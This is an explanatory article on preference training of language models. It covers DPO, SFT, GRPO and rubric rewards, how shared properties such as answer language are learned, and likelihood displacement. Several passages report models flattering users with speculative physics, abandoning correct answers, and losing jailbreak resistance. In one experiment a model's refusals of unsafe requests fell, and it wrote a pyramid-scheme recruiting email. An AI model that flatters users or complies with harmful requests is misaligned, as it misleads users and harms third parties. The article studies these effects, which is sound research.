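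The student also learns mistakes that only the stronger teacher makes, because the teachers' answers differ there too. These mistakes harm the student when they align with its own errors, which is unlikely in a model with many dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the 80% student. Training also has to stop before the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

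### How large the difference must be

To find out how much the size of the difference matters, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen answers. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the difference between two models by the gap in their average ratings. Results after DPO improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off.

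The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and its benefit grew with that model's strength. For DPO, improving the chosen answers beyond the student's own level added little, though *What Matters in Data for DPO?* treats their quality as more important. The best DPO result with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. That comparison somewhat favors DPO, because the student had already been trained with SFT on answers from GPT-4o and people.

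Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers were better, as the hypothesis requires, but the probabilities of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own. If so, the result depends on how good both answers are, as well as on which one is better.

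The developers of *Olmo 3* adopted the method because they had run out of useful examples to imitate. Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on their benchmarks and their own model scored 70.3, but more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered their model's score on all ten tests. They think this was because the model had already trained on better material. Training on the same answers paired with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B raised scores, mostly in mathematics, code and logic puzzles, though the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The benefit lasted through later training. In a separate comparison, the model scored 74.1 after DPO and reinforcement learning, and 71.9 without DPO.

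Good pairs can still fail if the training setup is wrong. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. It reports that DPO at first left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, and helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks.

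### What the rejected answers should look like

A numerical rating measures how far apart two answers are, but not in which respects they should differ. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach that question through the change a developer wants to make. They define the Differential Information Distribution as the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the reference model's, rescaled to sum to 1:

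$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

An answer ranks high in this distribution if training made it much more likely, even if the trained model still rarely produces it. The score $s(y)$ that DPO assigns to an answer equals $\beta\log q(y)$ up to a constant.

Won and colleagues then work backward from the model the developer wants, $\pi^\star$. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, DPO recovers $\pi^\star$ when the rejected answers come from

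$$\pi_l(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^\star(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The writer of the rejected answers should thus be worse than the reference model in the same respects in which the target is better. Suppose the reference model answers Korean prompts in Korean 80% of the time, the target is 95%, and $\beta=1$. The formula then requires rejected answers that are in Korean 46% of the time and in English 54%. If the target is also 80%, the rejected answers should be in Korean 80% of the time too. The formula makes the view's practical advice exact for this example, because changing the model's language requires the two sources of answers to differ in language.

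The proof assumes that the pairs cover every possible answer. A dataset with only Korean answers to Korean prompts violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't determine what DPO will do to the share of English.

Won and colleagues also use the distribution to explain likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen answer falls during preference training. They argue that if the desired change is spread over many kinds of answer, the model must move probability away from the answers it currently favors, which often include the chosen ones. On this account, some displacement is part of what the model needs to learn. On UltraFeedback, they estimated the spread of the change at 464 to 696 nats, a unit of entropy, compared with 375 for the reference model's own answers. The probability of the chosen answers did fall. A variant of DPO that prevented the fall did better on factual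 questions but usually worse on open-ended instructions.

### Predicting behavior from the pairs

If a model learns from the differences between the two answers in each pair, it should be possible to measure those differences before training and predict how the model will change. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3.

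The researchers needed to measure thousands of properties without choosing them in advance, so they used a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. The dictionary had about 65,000 entries, called features, with roughly 128 active on a typical token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as religious writing or the stock phrases of a refusal.

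Bhalla and colleagues grouped related features and checked which groups were more active on the chosen answers than on the rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs, sampled its answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and measured the change in the same features. Their global method, which uses differences across the whole dataset, accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second method, which uses differences tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58% ($R^2$ = 0.58). Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

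Some of the predicted changes were unwelcome. The global method predicted weaker refusals of harmful requests, and the prompt-specific method predicted a habit of flattering users who sent speculative physics. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to remove unwanted habits, including heavy formatting, by changing the training.

### Sycophancy and playfulness

One of their tools, reward shaping, shows what can be done with a difference that is already in the data. Let $a(y)$ be the strength of a trait in an answer, measured from the model's internal activations, and let $m$ be the margin. To amplify the trait, the loss becomes

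$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\lambda\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose playful answers win exactly half of the pairs in which playfulness differs. Under ordinary DPO, their effects on playfulness cancel at the start of training, since each pair has a weight of 0.5. If the bracket times $\lambda$ is 2 when the playful answer wins and −2 when it loses, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the model learns to be playful. If both answers are equally playful, the bracket is zero and the pair's loss doesn't change at all.

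Bhalla and colleagues amplified playfulness in this way. A language model rated the results from 0 to 4, with the ordinary DPO model fixed at 0. Playfulness rose with every increase in $\lambda$, while general ability declined roughly in proportion. They also made the model's creative writing more poetic by reshaping the reward on 6,400 pairs, or 2.4% of the data. Its rating on a creative writing benchmark rose by 40 Elo points, and its reasoning scores hardly changed. A small number of pairs can be enough if they contain the right difference.

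Reducing sycophancy was much harder. The model was already highly sycophantic after SFT, and DPO changed this only slightly. Reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly the SFT level, and stronger shaping damaged general ability without reducing sycophancy further. Apart from the physics examples, Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic answers in the pairs and concluded that the data contained too little signal to change the trait.

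That explanation fits the formula, but the two experiments differ in other ways. One experiment increased a trait, while the other tried to reduce a trait that SFT had already established, and the researchers measured the traits on different scales. They also didn't test whether adding pairs that differed in sycophancy made the trait easier to change.

A trait can also change when the pairs contain no visible examples of it. Blank and colleagues studied a habit of abandoning correct answers, which spread through pairs that looked neutral. The model seems to have learned the habit from a difference between the two writers, as this view would predict, but a developer reading the pairs would have missed that difference.

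### What the measurements leave out

A quality gap of 0.55 could come from accuracy, detail or a mixture of the two. When Geng and colleagues read pairs from their best dataset, they found no one way in which the chosen answers were always better. Some solved a mathematics problem correctly when the rejected answer did not. Others gave more detail, or showed their reasoning when the rejected answer gave only a result. A dataset could have the same gap with no difference in language between the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers didn't test multilingual ability, so their results can't show what happened to it.

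A model with a better average can also be worse at a particular skill. Qwen 2.5 3B was better overall than the 1.5B model but worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It scored 57.6 on three tests of resistance, against 71.1 for the smaller model. The student's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it trained to prefer the 3B model's answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that it learned the larger model's weakness. However, the student's score also fell, to 82.0, after training on pairs from two Llama models, of which the larger was more resistant. Something besides the difference between the models that wrote the answers must have contributed, and Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts.

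Similarly, the $R^2$ of 0.9 doesn't show that properties without a difference between the answers stay fixed. In the global method of Bhalla and colleagues, a feature that is active on both answers cancels out, so the method predicts no change from it. A high $R^2$ shows that large differences usually go with large changes, but if 10% of the variation is unexplained, the typical error is still about a third of the typical spread in the changes, since $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$. An $R^2$ from a fitted line would also be the same if every group of features had shifted by an equal amount.

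One of Bhalla and colleagues' own experiments shows how a behavior can change without a direct comparison. In some Dolci pairs, the chosen answer was crude fan fiction and the rejected answer was a refusal to write it. The researchers searched for these pairs and removed them, but the model still became somewhat more inclined to write such stories after DPO. They found many more examples in the SFT data and suggest that other pairs strengthened a related behavior, which also strengthened this one.

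A difference between the answers may also not be enough if the model almost never shows the behavior to begin with. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to teach traits such as working the word "goblin" into explanations. They replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer had the trait, but this wasn't enough at their normal settings. They could have trained more aggressively, but that would have reduced the model's general ability. Instead, before running DPO, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to include the trait.

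## The view that shared qualities need a different training signal

When preference pairs failed to teach a model to mention goblins, Bhalla and colleagues put goblin mentions into the supervised fine-tuning answers first. The same approach could work for any quality that every answer should have, such as using the right language or refusing to help with a crime. A developer can show the model examples that have the quality, or score each answer on whether the quality is present.

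The argument for a different training signal starts from the fact that a preference label ranks two answers but doesn't rate either on an absolute scale, so one of two unsafe answers is still preferred. Imitation doesn't depend on a comparison. In the log-linear model, a preference between two Korean answers never changes the language weight, but imitating a Korean answer does, and the change is largest when the model rarely uses Korean.

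*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and another for safety on single answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The safety model can give two unsafe answers the same low score. Comparing the two answers would only have taught it which one was less bad.

### How much the chosen answers matter

If DPO learned only from the difference in quality, making both answers in every pair better by the same amount would not change the result. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes experiments that come close to testing this, using the SFT version of Tülu 3, which Geng and colleagues also started from. The researchers gathered five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and built pairs from selected ranks. The table shows results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of prompts on which a judge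 model prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed opponent's, corrected for length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second-best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second-best | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Second-worst | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

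Pairing the best answer with the second-best instead of the worst cut the average reward gap from 7.6 to 2.3 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 2.9 points. Using the second-worst answer as the chosen one, instead of the best, lowered the score by 10.7 points. That change also shrank the gap, to 3.6, so the drop can't be attributed to the quality of the chosen answers alone. But training on the best and second-best answers scored 7.8 points higher with an even smaller gap.

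Another set of experiments varied the two factors separately. Raising the reward of both answers by about 2 points, with the gap held at about 3.5, lifted the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. Widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5, with the chosen answers held fixed, lifted it only from 28.4 to 29.2. The same changes moved the GSM8K score by less than a point. The quality of the chosen answers thus mattered mainly for open-ended conversation, at least as a judge model rates it.

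This seems to conflict with a strict reading of the algebra, in which equal improvements to both answers cancel. But a reward score combines many properties, so a model can learn different things from pairs with the same reward gap. For example, two good answers may differ in depth or tone, while two bad ones may differ in whether they address the question at all.

### The optimum, and why online DPO resembles imitation

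*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also derives what DPO converges to without assuming that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the chosen answers come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the policy with the lowest loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

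The researchers infer that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model writes exactly like the source of the chosen answers.

Their own experiments used $\beta=0.1$, a value at which the formula takes the trained model well past the chosen answers. Suppose the reference model and the rejected answers are in Korean 90% of the time and the chosen answers 95%. At $\beta=1$, the trained model would use Korean 95% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power, which multiplies the odds of Korean by about 1,760 and brings its share to 99.99%. The formula therefore supports a ceiling only in a special case.

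It also doesn't help with a shared property. If chosen and rejected answers are in Korean equally often and language is unrelated to their other properties, the ratio for language is 1 and the reference model's odds of answering in Korean don't change. If neither source produces English answers, the ratio for an English answer is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

The stronger theoretical argument concerns online DPO, in which the chosen answers are fixed in advance and the model writes a new rejected answer at each step. While margins are small, each pair has a weight of about one half, and the average gradient of the loss is roughly

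$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\Big).$$

The second average is zero because a model's probabilities must sum to 1, which makes the log-probability gradients of its own answers cancel when each is weighted by its probability. This leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen answers, multiplied by $\beta/2$. The next term in the approximation adds a pull toward the reference model.

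The measurements are consistent with this derivation. On the best UltraFeedback answers, further SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 37.6. With the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, they scored 18.7 and 19.0, respectively. On the four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point.

Online DPO can teach a language without breaking the rule about shared properties. Suppose every chosen answer is in Korean, and the model generating the rejected answers currently uses Korean 90% of the time. One rejected answer in ten is in English, so the average difference in language is 0.1, the same push that SFT gives. The model learns to use Korean because some pairs compare it with English. A fixed dataset where both answers are always in Korean has no such pairs.

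### Reconciling this with weak chosen answers

These results seem to conflict with the finding that weak chosen answers can improve a stronger model. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since even training on the pairs of second-worst and worst answers doubled the starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score. When Geng and colleagues trained the same starting model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from the 1.5B model, its score on a version of that benchmark rose from 12.2 to 36.1. That is close to the best result in the table above, so the choice of benchmark can't fully explain the conflict.

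Several differences in setup might explain why the two papers' results differ. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* ranks five answers to the same prompt against one another, whereas Geng and colleagues compared the models that wrote the answers with the model in training. A "second-worst" answer could therefore be far below what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that range, since the AlpacaEval 2 score reached only 15.8 when the chosen answers came from the much weaker 1.5B model.

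The size of the gap may matter too. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond about half a point on a five-point scale. If nearly all the pairs in the other experiments were past that level, widening the gap would do little, and the quality of the chosen answers would account for most of the remaining variation. The two groups measured quality on different scales, so we can't tell from their published figures whether this was the case.

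The sources of the answers also differed. Geng and colleagues took both answers from one model family, which probably made the difference between them more consistent from prompt to prompt. The ranked answers came from a mixture of models, and choosing the answer with the highest reward model score also favors whatever style the reward model scores highly. A judge model may score the same style highly. Geng and colleagues also used more prompts, about 271,000. An experiment that changed these factors one at a time would show which of them matters.

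### Adding imitation to the preference loss

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two signals. A common compromise adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. ORPO has an SFT term built in.

For the Korean pair, the DPO part does not push the language weight. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a model that answers in Korean 90% of the time, the SFT part gives it a push of $0.2\times(1-0.9)=0.02$. This push weakens as the share of Korean answers rises, so at a constant step size, going from 90% to 99% takes about nine times as much training as going from 50% to 90%. Doubling $\alpha$ would halve both training times.

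The added SFT term also trains the model to copy everything else in the chosen answer. Answer A has three sentences and Answer B has one, so with $\beta=0.1$ the DPO part initially pushes the length weight up by $0.05\times2=0.1$. If the model's own answers average five sentences, the SFT part pushes the weight down by $0.2\times2=0.4$, and the model learns to write less even though the longer answer was preferred. An SFT term therefore suits chosen answers that are good enough to copy. Geng and colleagues deliberately used weak answers, which were not good enough.

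Imitation becomes unnecessary when the rejected answers cover every alternative. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the incorrect one. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone, and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. Such close scores are expected, because the rejected label was the only alternative to the correct one. They ran each setting only once, so the ranking may be due to chance.

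With two possible labels, let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. The SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang's version of DPO has no reference model, and its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, the same function with its input scaled by $\beta$. A question about King Sejong has far too many possible answers for a single rejected answer to represent all the alternatives to the correct one.

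### When the examples contain a misleading pattern

If imitation teaches everything in the chosen answers, flaws in those answers should hurt SFT most. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and KTO on nine datasets with built-in misleading patterns. In one, correct answers to questions about a passage tended to contain a date. In another, called omission, the chosen answer was "no answer". Each dataset had one version with the pattern in 10% of the examples and another with it in 90%. The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, for a total of 162 trained models. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%.

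| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, omission | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |
| Passage questions, date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.311 → 0.302 | 0.304 → 0.317 |
| Passage questions, certain words | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.305 → 0.307 | 0.311 → 0.306 |
| Mathematics, certain words | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.775 → 0.781 | 0.802 → 0.807 |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |

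SFT trains a model to imitate, so its collapse on omission is expected. DPO's small drop is harder to explain. If "no answer" was the chosen answer in most pairs and rarely the rejected one, then the two answers in most pairs differed in this respect, and DPO should have learned the pattern readily.

One possible reason is that DPO changed the models very little. Shuieh and colleagues ran DPO for one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, but SFT for three passes at 0.00002. After DPO, accuracy on passage questions stayed between 0.301 and 0.311 in seven of the eight conditions. In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.80 after DPO and between 0.51 and 0.63 after SFT. Geng and colleagues measured 0.837 for the same model on GSM8K, the source of these problems, before any further training. SFT thus seems to have damaged the model's mathematical ability, which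 DPO mostly preserved.

Imitation does better on the passage questions. With little contamination, SFT scored between 0.40 and 0.47, depending on the pattern, and DPO scored about 0.31. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that matching the whole answer helps the model attend to useful context. Another possible reason is that the chosen and rejected answers share a property. In their example about a motorcycle racer, both answers are sentences copied from the passage, but only the chosen one answers the question. SFT can teach a model to reply with a sentence from the passage, whereas DPO's comparison teaches only which sentence to pick. Because SFT also trained the model much harder, the experiment can't show how much of its lead comes from teaching the shared property.

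Scoring answers one at a time helps teach a shared property only if the score measures that property. KTO needs no pairs, but it still raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones. If all the answers are in Korean and the two groups have equal size and weight, their effects on how likely the model is to answer in Korean cancel out at the start of training.

### A reward for language

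Reinforcement learning allows a developer to write such a score directly. DeepSeek's developers first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for the required format. It became good at mathematics and programming, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 they added a language reward,

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}},$$

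which they computed on the model's reasoning and added to its other rewards.

To measure the effect, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores were slightly lower. The developers accepted the lower programming scores because people found the output easier to read. The reward required no preference pairs, and nobody had judged one language against another.

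DeepSeek's developers used GRPO, which still relies on comparing answers. It calculates each answer's advantage by standardizing its reward against the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

### Four sampled answers

Suppose the model writes four answers to the King Sejong question, and an answer earns one point if it is accurate and another if it is in Korean. If all four are in Korean and two are accurate, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Without the language reward, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be the same.

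The advantages would also be the same if all four answers were in English. The two accurate English answers would each get an advantage of 1, even though they received no reward for language. A reward that every sample shares cancels out, just as a shared property does in DPO.

One answer in a different language is enough to change this:

| Answer | Accuracy | Korean | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
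| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The accurate English answer now has a negative advantage, where accuracy alone would have given it 1. Adding the rewards before standardizing also gives it the same advantage as an inaccurate Korean answer. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardizing each reward within the group, then adding the results. In this example, that gives 1.58, −0.73, −0.42 and −0.42, so the English answer has the lowest advantage.

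DeepSeek's language reward is a fraction, which makes exact ties less common. Suppose four answers are all accurate and have language scores of 0.98, 0.99, 1 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the small standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. If only some of the answers are accurate, a difference of one or two hundredths in language score hardly matters. A graded reward can therefore have a strong effect once the model does the rest of the task well.

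### How often the samples agree

Sampling from the current model makes GRPO's limit less rigid than that of a fixed dataset. For a yes-or-no property that appears in a share $p$ of the model's answers, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that all $G$ answers in a group agree as

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If the model uses Korean 90% of the time, four answers to a question are all in the same language 66% of the time. With 16 answers per question, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, this falls to 19%. If the model uses Korean only 1% of the time, the figures are 96% for four answers and 85% for 16, and nearly all of those same-language groups are in the wrong language.

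Larger groups make agreement rarer, but a rare behavior remains hard to reinforce. In the log-linear model, a one-point reward for Korean pushes the language weight by $p(1-p)$ on average, before division by the standard deviation. At $p=0.9$ this is 0.09, close to the 0.10 from SFT. At $p=0.01$ it is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 from SFT. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation raises the 0.01 to about 0.1, which is a tenth of the push from SFT.

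Subtracting a fixed number instead of the group's average would not solve the problem. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the update on average, for the same reason that the second term vanished in online DPO. The model would still rarely produce the answer that deserves the reward, whereas an SFT example supplies that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1's developers used both signals. They began with thousands of SFT examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with the language reward.

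If every total reward in a group is equal, GRPO's formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Training on such a group can still change the model, because the penalty for departing from the reference model remains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems for which a model's 512 attempts at each had been either all right or all wrong. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. If the reference model often answered in the wrong language, these updates would move the trained model back toward doing the same.

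### Rubrics and more varied samples

Recent methods replace a single overall reward with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies to each answer, so they can reward many properties by name. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging one criterion at a time, because an overall verdict on originality, style and coherence can hide a difference in originality. Its scores come from comparisons between sampled answers, so the average score is always one half, even if all the answers become less original.

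Scoring each criterion separately doesn't supply a signal that the samples lack. *V-Rubrics* (2026) standardizes the scores on each criterion within a group of sampled answers, so a criterion on which every answer gets the same score contributes no gradient.

Answers often tie on the whole rubric. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and improving its own rubrics. They checked groups of answers to 100 prompts at five points in training. Every answer in the group got the same score in 27% to 32% of groups at the first four points, and in 44% at the last. The answers may have been nearly the same, or the rubric may have failed to distinguish answers that differed.

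Chen and colleagues' method separates these cases by measuring how much the wording and meaning of the answers vary. When a group's scores are close, it leaves the group out of training if the answers are alike. If they differ, it saves a pair and later trains the model to write a rubric that tells the two apart. The method averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule. Identical scores still occurred in 24.5% of groups, mostly because all the answers scored highly. That is harmless if the rubric covers everything the developer wants, but if it omits language, a group of otherwise excellent answers in the wrong language can score just as highly.

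Rubrics help most when they expose differences that another reward misses. *ARBOR* (2026) describes training a model to search for information, with a basic reward for the final answer. In some groups, every attempt received the same reward. Adding rubric scores for the search process distinguished between attempts in 32% to 42% of these tied groups. The improvement was greatest where every attempt had failed, since some failed searches were more promising than others.

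*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several other methods that try to avoid tied groups. DAPO discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones, while GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. These methods save computation, but they don't add a behavior that the model never shows. A model that always answers in English will keep answering in English however often a developer resamples.

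RL-ZVP builds a signal for tied groups from the model's uncertainty about each token. That keeps training going, but uncertainty doesn't indicate which language the user wanted. EDGE-GRPO uses guided error correction to create variety within a group. A correction can add something the model would not have written by itself, such as a Korean version of an English answer, and the language reward can then score the two versions differently.

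## The view that preference training changes shared properties anyway

An update that favors one Korean answer over another can also change how often the model answers in Korean, because a neural network has no separate weight for language. On this view, a property that both answers share is at greater risk of unintended change than one on which they differ, because nothing in the loss corrects the change.

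### How both answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin. In an earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, training raised the log-probability of Answer A by 2 and lowered that of Answer B by 3, which gave a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Lowering A's log-probability by 2 and B's by 7 gives the same margin and loss. Both answers are then less likely than before, so other answers must have become more likely, since probabilities sum to 1. The loss is 0.47 whether those are better Korean answers or English ones.

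Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance if they mean the opposite. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement is a particular concern in mathematics, where few answers are correct.

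A fall in the chosen answer's probability doesn't prove that a shared property has changed. A 60-token answer might start with a log-probability of −100, which is a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$, so its fall adds almost nothing to the probability of other answers. The property becomes noticeably less common only if the same update also lowers the probability of the many similar answers the model could write. Researchers have to check this by measuring behavior, such as how often the model answers in Korean or refuses a request.

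### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested for displacement using single-token replies. They showed a model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of replies. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Training for "Yes" over "No" was less harmful. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but its probability went to other spellings of the same word.

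The explanation lies in the last step of the model's computation. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state, $h$. Each token $z$ has its own list, $W_z$, and its score is the product $W_z\cdot h$. Training on the pair moves the hidden state in the direction $W_w-W_l$, the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. The score of any other token therefore changes in proportion to

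$$W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l).$$

Suppose each list contains a single number that measures agreement, with 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The number for the chosen token, "No", minus the number for the rejected token, "Never", is $-2-(-3)=1$, so training increases $h$. If $h$ rises by 1, the score changes by 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". A model that began with 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes" ends with 24% "No", 1% "Never" and 75% "Yes". "No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now 23 times as likely, which lowers the loss. A person would say both replies disagree with the statement, but in this model "Never" disagrees slightly more, so training on the pair reduces disagreement and makes "Yes" more likely.

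The published drops are the largest falls between any two steps of training, so they may be temporary. Razin and colleagues also list which tokens had gained the most probability after 5, 25 and 100 steps. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after 5 steps, but by step 25 the tokens with the largest gains were variants of "no". In the Llama-3-8B runs, the probability of "Sure" was 0.86 higher after 100 steps than at the start, so its drop to 0.39 was temporary. The Llama runs would not meet the paper's formal definition of displacement, which compares the start of training with the end.

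### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because it measured behavior. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a training set of about 370 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and if both or neither were refusals, the answer with the higher reward model score won. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

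After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, which it had refused twice to write before training.

This is hard to explain with the log-linear model. Whenever the two answers differed in refusal, the refusal was labeled as preferred, so the direct signal could only favor refusing. A systematic preference among the refusals for some other property that correlates with refusal might have offset that signal, but this is unlikely because Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of with the reward model.

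They traced the problem to pairs whose answers look similar to the model. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen answer's tokens, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Their similarity score, called CHES, is

$$H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, medium or high scores. The chosen answers always lost more probability when the score was higher. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict this drop. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions and a longer answer adds more of them to the sum.

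For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues normalized the scores by length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. Training on these raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full data also prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate less. The table shows how much the average log-probability of the chosen answers changed.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
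|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO, least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, refusals paired with non-refusals from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

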